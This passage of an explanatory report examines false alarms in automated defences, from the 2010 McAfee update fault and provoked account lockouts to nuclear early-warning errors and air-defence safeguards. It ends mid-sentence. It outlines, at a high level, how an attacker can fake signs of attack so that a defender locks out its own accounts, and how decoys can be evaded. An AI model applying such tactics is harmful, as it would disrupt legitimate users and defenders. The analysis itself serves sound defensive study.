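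McAfee said the fault affected less than 1 per cent of its corporate customers (Dark Reading, *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, 2010). Its chief executive later said it had affected more than 100 large corporate customers and several thousand consumers (CIOL, *McAfee outlook misses software bug bites*). Counting customers understates the damage, because one customer may have thousands of computers. Four reports alone add up to 37,500 machines. The Independent cited reports of 8,000 at the University of Michigan's health system and medical school and 2,500 at a hospital in Syracuse, New York. A security expert told Dark Reading of 17,000 at a Swedish telephone company and 10,000 in local government.

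Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk* put the number of affected computers in the thousands and possibly the hundreds of thousands. It also reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without trauma.

McAfee told customers that it had not tested that version of Windows with the latest version of its own software. 404 Tech Support (2010), in an account of a company briefing, reports that an engineer had changed the test environment to match a government defence customer's, and nobody changed it back. McAfee publicly confirmed that a change to its test environment had let the faulty update through, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

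Quarantine is normally easy to reverse because the software keeps the file and can restore it. Here it disabled the computers that needed to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. IEEE Spectrum cites an estimate of 30 minutes per computer, at which rate repairing 37,500 computers would take nearly 19,000 hours. Before automating an action, a defender therefore needs to check that the action won't disable anything required to undo it.

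Security software still makes such mistakes, though usually with milder results. TechSpot (2026) reported that in September 2026 Microsoft fixed a fault that had made Defender flag Google search links as threats. Microsoft could correct it centrally because the users' computers still worked.

### Turning the defence against its owner

McAfee's false detection was an accident, but an attacker can cause one deliberately. An attacker who makes a legitimate party look hostile may get the defender to cut it off. The victim could be a supplier whose address the attacker has forged, or employees whose accounts seem to be taking part in an attack. In a demonstration against Microsoft Defender, a security researcher faked signs of an attack, which led the software to disable all 18 accounts in a network domain, including the administrator's, so that nobody could use the domain.

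A strict threshold is little protection against this, because the attacker manufactures whatever evidence it requires.

Flooding the defence with false alarms can also help an attacker. Analysts may overlook the real intrusion, or the owner may switch off automatic blocking because it keeps interrupting work. Axelsson, citing a 1948 source, notes that guards likewise respond less carefully to a burglar alarm when they are used to false ones.

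The owner can exempt essential accounts and machines from automatic action, as Microsoft's software allows. Exempting the administrator would have prevented the complete lockout in the demonstration. But intruders want an administrator's account most, and the exemption leaves it without a fast response. The exemption makes sense only if the account has other strong protection or somebody is always available to act on alerts about it.

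### Honeypots and planted passwords

Defenders can get better evidence by setting their own decoys, such as a honeypot (a fake server) or a planted credential (a username and password left where an intruder may find it). Almost nobody has an innocent reason to use either.

Suppose 1 login session in 50,000 belongs to an intruder, the same proportion as in Axelsson's records. An intruder has a 30 per cent chance of trying the planted password, while a legitimate user does so once in 10 million sessions. An attempt to use the password multiplies the odds that the session is an intruder's by 3 million, which makes an intrusion about 98 per cent likely. The decoy misses 70 per cent of intruders, but an alarm from it gives the defender good reason to isolate the machine at once.

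A fake server gives weaker evidence of a break-in than a planted password, because a program that scans the whole network will touch it. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts and were not on the centre's list of authorised scanners. Some belonged to legitimate scanners and web crawlers that other departments had set up without telling the security team. A fake server on the public internet gives even weaker evidence, since outsiders scan everything they can reach. An intruder who recognises a decoy can avoid it, or trigger it deliberately so that the defence isolates a machine the owner needs.

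### Striking back

A machine or account that accesses a honeypot is probably under an attacker's control, but the defender still doesn't know who the attacker is. The defender can isolate a hijacked machine without knowing, because that is right whoever controls it, but the attacker's identity matters a great deal if the defender wants to strike back, for example by breaking into the supposed attacker's computer or disabling it.

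While the intruder controlled the Illinois server, it scanned at least 250 outside computers and tried to guess passwords on others. An automatic system at one of those targets would have correctly identified the server as the source, but striking back would have damaged a research centre that was itself a victim. In another incident, attackers used one of the centre's open ports to bounce a flood of traffic at somebody else, who would also have seen the centre as the source.

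Such cases are probably common. Yang and colleagues estimate that networks of automated programs, which often run on hijacked machines, were behind two-thirds of the attacking addresses with enough connections to analyse. About three-quarters of all attacking addresses were active on only one day, so a late counterattack might hit a computer that has since been repaired or an address that now belongs to somebody else.

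Containment leaves attackers free to try again, and some of those at Illinois returned for weeks or months. Striking back might deter them or disable their equipment, but if the defender identifies the right computer 90 per cent of the time, 100 counterattacks will hit about 10 outsiders. Those outsiders never agreed to the risk, and the defender may be unable to repair the damage, whereas a wrongful isolation mostly harms the organisation that chose to automate it. Most countries also make it a crime for a private company to break into someone else's computer, even in response to an attack.

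The need to act quickly does not justify striking back either. Once the defender has isolated the affected machines, the intruder can do little more through them, so investigators have time to trace the attack and contact the police, the internet provider or the owner of the computer it came from.

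## How has nuclear early warning handled false alarms?

A ballistic missile launch can't be reversed, unlike a mistaken network block. Early-warning systems are meant to alert leaders to a nuclear attack before the warheads land, possibly in time to respond. They regularly raise false alarms, but none has led to a launch so far.

### What the sensors see

Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself minutes later. After investigating a series of false alarms, two US senators explained why the satellites' detection threshold is hard to set. The sensors must be sensitive enough to miss no launch, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar infrared signals (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*).

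A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a long-range attack, compared with about 15 from the older radars, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Checking the warning and reaching the president takes up much of that time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

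Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has exploded. US officials usually call this "launch under attack", which other writers reserve for firing after the first warheads have landed. The alternative is to wait for confirmed detonations and retaliate with whatever forces survive. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, says that waiting is the standard Russian procedure. In the Soviet system, a warning could at most trigger a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate.

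### The Senate's count

US officers assessed warnings in a series of telephone conferences, each involving more senior people than the last. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held over an 18-month period.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
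| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

Possible threats came up about three times every two weeks in 1979 and more than five times every two weeks in early 1980. None was an attack, so the warnings had zero precision, although some sensors had detected real rockets. The figures for display conferences leave out most computer faults. NORAD kept no record of these faults before June 1980, and its spokesmen could say only that they might happen two or three times a year.

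*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. The senators' figure of four is probably right, because NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, records only a display conference that day.

Only two of the four threat assessments concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine training area near the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible paths reached the United States. The conference on that launch ended after five minutes, once officers knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

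### November 1979: a test on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. Data from software that simulated an attack had entered the live warning system. In a memorandum included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles of all kinds.

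Satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Some of them sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon, where officers noticed within 60 seconds that the data contradicted the warning. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference had dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD itself assessed that no attack was under way, so the two figures may describe different moments.

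By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) states that US bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's account is the better evidence. Although he had a reason to sound reassuring, he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the alarm, to a president who could check what he said.

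The popular story that a technician loaded the wrong tape is also doubtful. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate test centre, which GAO says cost $16 million.

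### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty chip worth 46 cents began changing some of the zeros to 2s.

At 2:26 a.m. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Defense Secretary Brown to Carter. Ten minutes later the Pentagon's screen began to show missiles too, including 220 that had supposedly already landed.

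Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. But the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. Hart and Goldwater found that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because calling the conference had already started the takeoff procedure.

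The chip had caused a six-second false display on 28 May, and it failed again on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. New software meant to catch the error missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD's staff could not see the false numbers they were sending out, because their own screens received the data by another route. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and added a display of outgoing warnings. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, but in most conditions they now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

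The best-known anecdote about these alarms may also date from this night. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, heard it from Brzezinski and wrote in his memoirs that an aide, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Odom rang again to cancel the warning a minute before Brzezinski was going to call Carter. Gates connects the calls with the exercise tape of 1979, but Kimball dates them to June 1980. June seems more likely because the hour fits, a total of 2,200 looks like an error caused by the chip, and Odom listened in on that night's conference.

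### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of a US missile, then more, up to five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked such warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, calculated that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. They call this a guess, but the Soviet Union apparently began watching US missile fields from a second angle the following year, which would have helped against this problem.

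Petrov could not immediately check the alarm against a second kind of sensor, because the ground radars could not have seen the missiles until minutes later. He judged the alarm false in under five minutes because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles and knew that the new system had flaws. He told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure when he phoned his superiors to report a false alarm. He then had to wait about 15 minutes to find out whether he was right. The radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

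Few Soviet documents about the alarm are public, and most of what people know comes from Petrov's interviews. Retellings often claim more than he did. Sweeney (2022) writes in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that Petrov decided not to notify his superiors, but an alert had already gone to the general staff automatically, so he could not have concealed it. He told them he thought it was wrong, which took courage in a system whose designers were proud that computers made the assessment.

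Podvig's account of Soviet procedures makes it unlikely that Petrov alone prevented the alarm from leading to war. The Soviet practice was to wait for detonations, and three further levels of command would have assessed the warning before any decision. This is hard to reconcile with Chatham House's view that the alarm could very easily have ended in nuclear retaliation. But procedures are only a guide to what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

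### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a four-stage rocket rising off Norway's northern coast. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its altitude and range resembled those of a US Trident submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). A single missile could plausibly have opened an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could have blinded its radars before a larger strike.

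Officers cleared up the mistake by tracking the rocket, which was heading towards the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. According to most accounts, this took minutes, though one Russian newspaper reported that the whole crisis lasted about half an hour. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

President Boris Yeltsin then said publicly that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the device for communicating with commanders in an attack, for the first time. Some Western writers concluded that he had come within minutes of ordering a launch. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Russian journalists suggested as a motive that the war in Chechnya had made the army look weak. The government has never disclosed the details, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing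 the Risk of Accidental Launch*, so neither version is proven. Either way, a plan that waits for detonations would not have called for a launch in response to one rocket.

### What a second kind of sensor can miss

The United States expects both satellites and radars to detect an attack before it treats the warning as confirmed. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar echo. This check works well when nothing is there, as in 1979, 1980 and 1983. It would not have helped in 1995, because the rocket was real and a satellite would probably have detected its exhaust too.

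The check also fails if both kinds of data pass through the same faulty equipment. In 1980 the satellites and the coastal radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all the main command posts, but data from the other radars went only to NORAD, which processed it and passed on the results. If a fault at NORAD had produced false reports of long-range missiles from those other radars, officers elsewhere would have had no direct feed from the radars to check against and would have had to rely on the satellites and a telephone call.

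An attack from nearby submarines might destroy the radar or leave no time for it to confirm the first sensor's warning. If the radar were destroyed, a commander who insisted on radar confirmation could wrongly conclude that no missiles were coming.

A crisis makes any false alarm more believable. Suppose a warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000. If the odds are 1 to 10 million on a calm day, the warning raises them to only 1 to 10,000. If a crisis has already raised them to 1 to 100, the same warning makes them 10 to 1. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension. Tension was higher when Petrov received his alarm in 1983. A US intelligence board later concluded that a NATO exercise six weeks after it may have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", according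 to the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015).

Frequent false alarms can also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent this. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after officers recognised the June error, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

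### Estimating the risk

Researchers usually estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war by multiplying how often serious false alarms occur, how much of the time a crisis would make them believable, and how likely leaders are to launch in response. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler did this for the United States and Russia in 2013, and their estimates of the yearly risk varied by more than a factor of 100.

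| Serious false alarms a year | Share of time in crisis | Chance of launch on a false alarm in a crisis | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 1 in 50 |

The Senate's count narrows only the first column. Equipment faults caused two threat assessments in 18 months, or a little more than one a year, though GAO found in 1985 that false events had continued despite the repairs. The last column is close to guesswork, because no president has ever joined a missile attack conference. The lack of a war is also weak evidence, since even with a 1 in 50 chance of a launch each year, there would be a 45 per cent chance of getting through 40 years without one. The table also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and watching more closely.

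Other models estimate the chance that officers will resolve an alarm before leaders have to decide. If resolving an alarm takes three minutes on average, and the times follow the usual exponential pattern, 19 per cent of alarms will still be unresolved after five minutes and 4 per cent after ten. If the average is six minutes, 19 per cent will still be unresolved after ten. A few more minutes therefore make a large difference under either assumption, even though the risk itself is very uncertain.

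### The argument over launch on warning

Defenders of launch on warning argue that an enemy, who knows where the missile silos are, has less reason to strike first if the missiles will be launched before its warheads arrive. They also argue that an early strike might kill the leaders or cut their links to the forces, leaving nobody able to order retaliation. Warrior Maven argues that claims of near misses are greatly exaggerated, since no warning ever led to a missile attack conference. The bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 were taking a reversible precaution, which SAC later reversed.

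Critics of launching on warning object that it is irreversible and would rest on data that nobody had time to verify. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, argued that US planners weakened an important safeguard when they adopted this option in the late 1970s, because commanders had previously expected confirmation that an attack was real. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, thought officials were too quick to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape for weaknesses in their design of the whole system. Precautionary alerts can also prompt the other side to raise its own. When journalists asked in 1980 what would happen if Soviet officers responded to a US alert this way, a US official could only say they hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

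The expected-cost rule favours the critics at the moment of decision. Launching does not stop warheads already on their way, so a president who wrongly waits mainly loses the missiles in the silos, while one who wrongly launches starts a nuclear war. If starting the war is 10,000 times as bad as losing the missiles, the president should be more than 99.99 per cent sure that the attack is real before launching. Defenders can accept this and still want the option, because an enemy who believes the president might use it is less likely to attack.

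A country has little need to fire early if enough of its weapons, and the means to command them, would survive an attack, as with submarines at sea that can still receive orders. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government kept the ability to launch during an attack but said that it did not rely on doing so. The Soviet Union tried to reduce the need to fire early in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a deep bunker launch a largely automatic strike if they had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding. A false alarm caused by sunlit clouds could not have met those conditions. But Perimeter left the last decision to very few people, who would have known little about what was happening outside.

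### Artificial intelligence and the decision to launch

By 2026 the United States had made several commitments to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law passed the following month states that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

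These commitments still allow AI in early warning, where it could help to tell a missile's exhaust from a bright cloud. The American promise goes further than the agreement with China because it covers the information given to the president as well as the decision. The part about information is harder to keep. In June 1980, people made every decision, and they could reject the false attack because some of their screens took data straight from the sensors. If a single AI system processed everything they saw, they would still make the decisions but would have nothing to check its output against.

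## Which safeguards reduce wrongful engagements, and what do they cost?

Like the nuclear command posts, an air-defence site can check an alarm against a separate sensor, and it has several other safeguards. Nearly all of them let some real attacks through or slow the defence down, so a designer has to compare the mistakes each one prevents with the attacks it lets through.

### Confirmation by a second sensor

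Suppose a sensor detects 95 per cent of targets and wrongly reports 1 per cent of non-targets as targets. The site adds a second sensor of the same quality and fires only if both report a target. If their errors are independent, both wrongly report only 0.01 per cent of non-targets (1 per cent of 1 per cent). But both detect only about 90 per cent of targets, so the share of missed targets nearly doubles.

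If half of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, the joint false-positive rate is 0.5 per cent. The site then misses as many targets as before but prevents only half of the false alarms. Other ways of combining sensors give different results.

| Rule for firing | Targets engaged | Non-targets engaged |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two report, independent errors | 90% | 0.01% |
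| Both of two report, half of false alarms shared | 90% | 0.5% |
| Either of two reports, independent errors | 99.8% | 2% |
| Any two of three report, independent errors | 99.3% | 0.03% |

The last rule improves on a single sensor in both columns, but the site has to buy and maintain three sensors that fail for different reasons.

Two sensors' separate error rates aren't enough to work out how often they err together. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) notes that earlier methods for combining correlated yes-or-no reports need some prior information about the sensors' joint behaviour. To measure this, testers have to run both sensors on the same objects at the same time. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, they would need about 10,000 non-targets to collect 100 false alarms from the first sensor and count how many of those objects the second also misidentified.

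### When munitions check each other's targets

*Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) simulated eight munitions searching for targets at unknown locations. Munitions misclassified 20 per cent of the false targets they encountered as real, and half of the attacks on real targets destroyed them.

Dunkel compared three arrangements. In the first, each munition attacked only what it had found itself. In the second, any munition could attack a target that another had reported. In the third, munitions also had to look at an object more than once before any of them could attack it. The table gives the average number of targets killed, followed by the average number of attacks on false targets.

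| False targets per 100 sq km | Independent | Shared targets | Shared targets, repeated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 / 0 | 1.93 / 0 | 1.89 / 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.79 / 1.28 | 1.49 / 0.88 | 1.76 / 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.65 / 2.35 | 1.32 / 1.65 | 1.85 / 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.39 / 3.72 | 0 / 0 | 1.78 / 0.41 |

Repeated checks took time, so the munitions that made them searched less ground and killed slightly fewer real targets when false targets were absent or rare, though this difference may be due to chance. As false targets became more common, the munitions that checked did better because they had wasted fewer warheads.

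Sharing targets without checking them led to fewer target kills than working independently at every density. At the highest density, the best setting was never to attack, given that Dunkel weighted killing targets and avoiding false attacks equally. Gillen had also found in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes* (2001) that cooperative attack alone could not make up for a higher rate of false attacks, although it helped when warheads were weak.

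These simulations probably overstate the benefit of repeated checks. Dunkel decided each identification by a random draw that did not depend on the viewing angle, so a second look could correct the first even if the view had not changed. A good decoy might fool every munition on every look. The simulated munitions also communicated perfectly. The results in the table come from a limited second round of experiments. The first round had rewarded hits instead of kills, which led the munitions to attack the same few targets repeatedly.

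### Graded response

A crew that can track, warn or jam an object before destroying it can act on weaker evidence without firing. Suppose that letting an attack drone through costs 100, wrongly shooting at something costs 400, and wrongly jamming it costs 10. Jamming stops 60 per cent of attack drones and shooting stops 90 per cent. If p is the probability that the object is an attack drone, the expected costs are:

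- **Watch:** 100p
- **Jam:** 40p + 10(1 − p)
- **Shoot:** 10p + 400(1 − p)

With a jammer, the crew should watch when the probability that a detection is an attack drone is below 14 per cent, jam when it is between 14 and 93 per cent, and shoot when it is higher. Without a jammer, the crew should shoot when the probability is above 82 per cent. The jammer therefore lets the crew act at a lower probability, but raises the threshold for shooting.

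However, jamming can disrupt passing airliners' radar, communications and GPS, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). If the harm from wrongful jamming near an airport is rated 100 instead of 10, the crew should be about 63 per cent sure before it jams. In November 2026 five US government departments made an unpublished agreement that the Federal Aviation Administration would assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and could restrict airspace where it saw a need.

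Trying the milder response first also takes time. A drone flying at 50 metres a second gets a kilometre closer during 20 seconds of jamming. A warning takes less time, but a failure to reply is weak evidence of hostility. Iran Air 655, a civilian airliner, did not answer the USS Vincennes's warnings before the ship shot it down.

### Limits on area, time, target type and shots

Operating limits can prevent harm even when the identification is wrong. The laser that US agencies fired in Texas in February 2026 runs a series of checks each time the operator presses the fire button. Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026) reports that the laser will not fire if it points into a protected zone, has not locked onto a target or fails any other check.

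The FAA and the Pentagon tested the system in New Mexico that March, partly by firing it at the fuselage of a Boeing 767. They concluded that the automatic shutoff consistently prevented unsafe shots and that the beam could not cause catastrophic damage to an aircraft, even at the weapon's maximum effective range. This is good evidence that the laser is unlikely to bring down an airliner. But none of the checks that the manufacturer lists concerns who owns the target, so they would not have saved the border agency's drone. After that mistake, the FAA expanded the no-fly area around Fort Hancock, according to Reuters' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*, so the poor coordination also restricted civil aviation.

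Limiting the time a system spends in automatic mode reduces the number of harmless objects it can encounter in that mode. If automatic mode causes one wrongful engagement every 50 hours on average, leaving it on for a 30-day month causes about 14. Switching it on for only ten hours of raids causes an average of 0.2, but the defence is then slower to respond to attacks outside those hours. Restricting automatic fire to objects that fly like ballistic missiles protects most aircraft, but leaves cruise missiles and drones to the crew.

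Limiting how many shots a system can fire before it needs new permission limits the damage from a single mistake. If Iron Dome had needed new permission after four interceptors in March 2018, it would have wasted at most four on machine-gun fire before a person had to decide whether to continue. But against ten real rockets, the crew would have had only seconds to approve more.

The original US directive on autonomous weapons required only a time limit on engagements, and the 2023 version added a geographic limit (Scharre, 2023). The new version also softened a requirement to "ensure" that weapons work as expected to one of providing "sufficient confidence" that they will. This version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and says this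 does not mean never engaging targets. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but makes a senior official responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

### Safe corridors

Friendly aircraft can return along agreed routes, at agreed heights and speeds, where batteries hold fire. The Defense Science Board recommended such corridors after the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq. Patriot batteries there had faced nine threatening missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

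If 95 per cent of those sorties had stayed in corridors, 2,050 would have flown elsewhere. A system that mislabelled 1 sortie in 1,000 would then have raised about 2 false alarms outside the corridors, compared with 41 across all sorties. If all nine missiles had also come from outside them, the system's precision would have risen from 18 to about 81 per cent with no improvement in the sensor.

An enemy who discovers a corridor can fly down it, so the defender may have to change the routes often or guard them with fighters. Changing routes can cause confusion, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to follow the route. A corridor also protects nobody if air-defence crews don't know where it is. Iran Air 655 and flight 752 were both in approved civil air corridors, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Cove recommends displaying corridors to every air-defence unit, and argues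 that a military liaison officer at Tehran's airport might have got that information to the launcher crew that shot down flight 752.

### Aborting after launch

Some missiles can receive a command to turn away or destroy themselves. Whether the crew has time to send it depends mostly on range. If a missile flies at 1,000 metres a second and the crew needs 12 seconds to notice a mistake and send the command, they can save an aircraft 20 kilometres away but not one 5 kilometres away. Shells cannot be recalled, and neither can a missile that has no link to its launcher.

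Under the US directive, an operator supervising a weapon must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". For a short-range gun, this mostly means preventing the next burst.

The option to abort will do little good unless someone looks for new evidence during the missile's flight. One crew member can keep checking the target's identity after launch while another follows the missile. An enemy who could imitate the abort command could turn away missiles that were about to hit real targets. Authenticating the command adds cost and another part that can fail.

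### Matching the mode to the conditions

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control of Patriot because future batteries would probably have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time. A single mode may therefore be wrong for some of the objects on the screen. A site can set modes by type of target as well as by time, and the rules below are one way to do this.

| Condition | Mode | Who makes the change |
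|---|---|---|
| Normal, with friendly or civil traffic | A person approves each shot | Nobody, because this is the default |
| Mass missile raid, airspace closed | Automatic fire at objects that fly like missiles | The site commander, for 30 minutes at a time |
| IFF or data link fails | A person approves each shot, except against ballistic missiles | The software, with an alarm to the crew and headquarters |

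Automatic mode expires unless the commander renews it, so a tired crew cannot leave it on by accident. When IFF fails, the display should show that identification is unavailable instead of labelling silent aircraft "unknown". The Gettysburg's crew had no such warning when the ship's IFF was down. Readying the launchers should never count as permission to fire, as it did in one Patriot shootdown.

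Under the third rule, an enemy could slow the defence by jamming IFF just before an attack. The exception for ballistic missiles limits this risk, because no friendly aircraft should fly like one, but the defence would still be slower against cruise missiles. A site that expects jamming therefore needs another way to identify friendly aircraft, such as corridors or a telephone line to air traffic control.

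The Cove suggests that automatic mode might have recognised both Iran Air 655 and flight 752 as friendly. This is plausible for Iran Air 655, since the ship's computer had the correct altitude and civil code. It is less convincing for flight 752 because, by Iran's account, the software would have used the same wrong bearings as the operator. The Cove still recommends a human check in every mode.

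Commanders may have less freedom to choose slower modes in future. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of war and adversaries' use of AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

### Testing

A system that makes no mistakes in testing may still make them in use. If its true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So testers who see no errors in n trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the same rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

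To show that a system wrongly engages fewer than 1 in 20,000 harmless aircraft, testers need about 60,000 trials without an error. If there is one error, they can only show a rate below about 1 in 12,600. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 20,000 will get through the trials without an error only 5 per cent of the time. A system with a tenth of that rate will still fail about a quarter of the time, so manufacturers have to aim for a rate far below the limit.

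The trials must also be independent. Replaying 200 recorded flights 300 times each produces 60,000 runs, but these may provide little more evidence than the 200 flights alone. Completing 200 trials without an error shows only that the error rate is below 1.5 per cent.

Testers have to include realistic friendly traffic, with enough trials of each kind of aircraft. If only 600 of the 60,000 trials involve helicopters, a result with no errors shows only that the system mislabels fewer than 1 helicopter in 200. Test traffic should also include aircraft with dead transponders and jets descending fast towards the battery, since these are the friendly aircraft most likely to look hostile.

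Tests also need to include decoys, because results on ordinary traffic are weak evidence of how the software will treat objects designed to fool it. The US directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A good result may not hold once the decoys change, and the directive also requires testers to confirm that the software can be reprogrammed quickly.

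All this takes time, during which a site may have no defence. Pentagon leaders have become less willing to accept these delays for counter-drone equipment. The September 2026 memorandum that sped up legal reviews of this equipment also allows interim approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum tells officials to reuse other agencies' test results, and stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must now record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

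Counting the harm from delay is reasonable, because an undefended site may fail to stop a real attack. But an official who rejects a request must also sign an explanation, which makes refusal harder than approval. Test results from one site should be reused at another only if the traffic is similar. Passing tests in an empty desert does not show that a jammer is safe beside an airport, so the services should treat that move as a material change. Interim approval is easier to defend for mild responses. With 300 error-free trials, testers can show an error rate below 1 per cent, which may be good enough for a jammer in a remote place but not for a missile battery near an air route.

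### Recording observations as observations

A report should describe what a sensor measured or a person saw before identifying the object. "Two lights moving north at 20:06" remains useful even if the lights turn out to be an airliner's, whereas "drone incident" records a guess as fact. Denmark's armed forces switched to this practice in 2025, a week into the country's wave of sightings.

The report also needs to show where the information came from, so that a commander doesn't mistake one radar track relayed by three units for three confirmations. An analyst can later add an identification, the evidence for it and the time of the decision, without deleting the original entry. The site can use these records to calculate its base rate and count its mistakes.

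The main drawback is extra work for busy crews. People may also ignore a report labelled "observation", or hold it back until someone has validated it. The site can avoid that delay by sending the report at once and its status later, so that soldiers who need to take shelter don't have to wait for an analyst.

### A worked design for one site

Suppose 10,000 harmless aircraft and 50 attackers come near a site in a month. Forty of the attackers arrive in a single raid, when the airspace is closed and only 10 harmless aircraft are nearby. The other 10 attackers arrive one at a time among normal traffic.

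Under Rules A, the site fires automatically whenever one sensor reports a target. The sensor detects 95 per cent of attackers and wrongly reports 1 per cent of harmless aircraft as targets.

Rules B work the same way during the raid. At other times:

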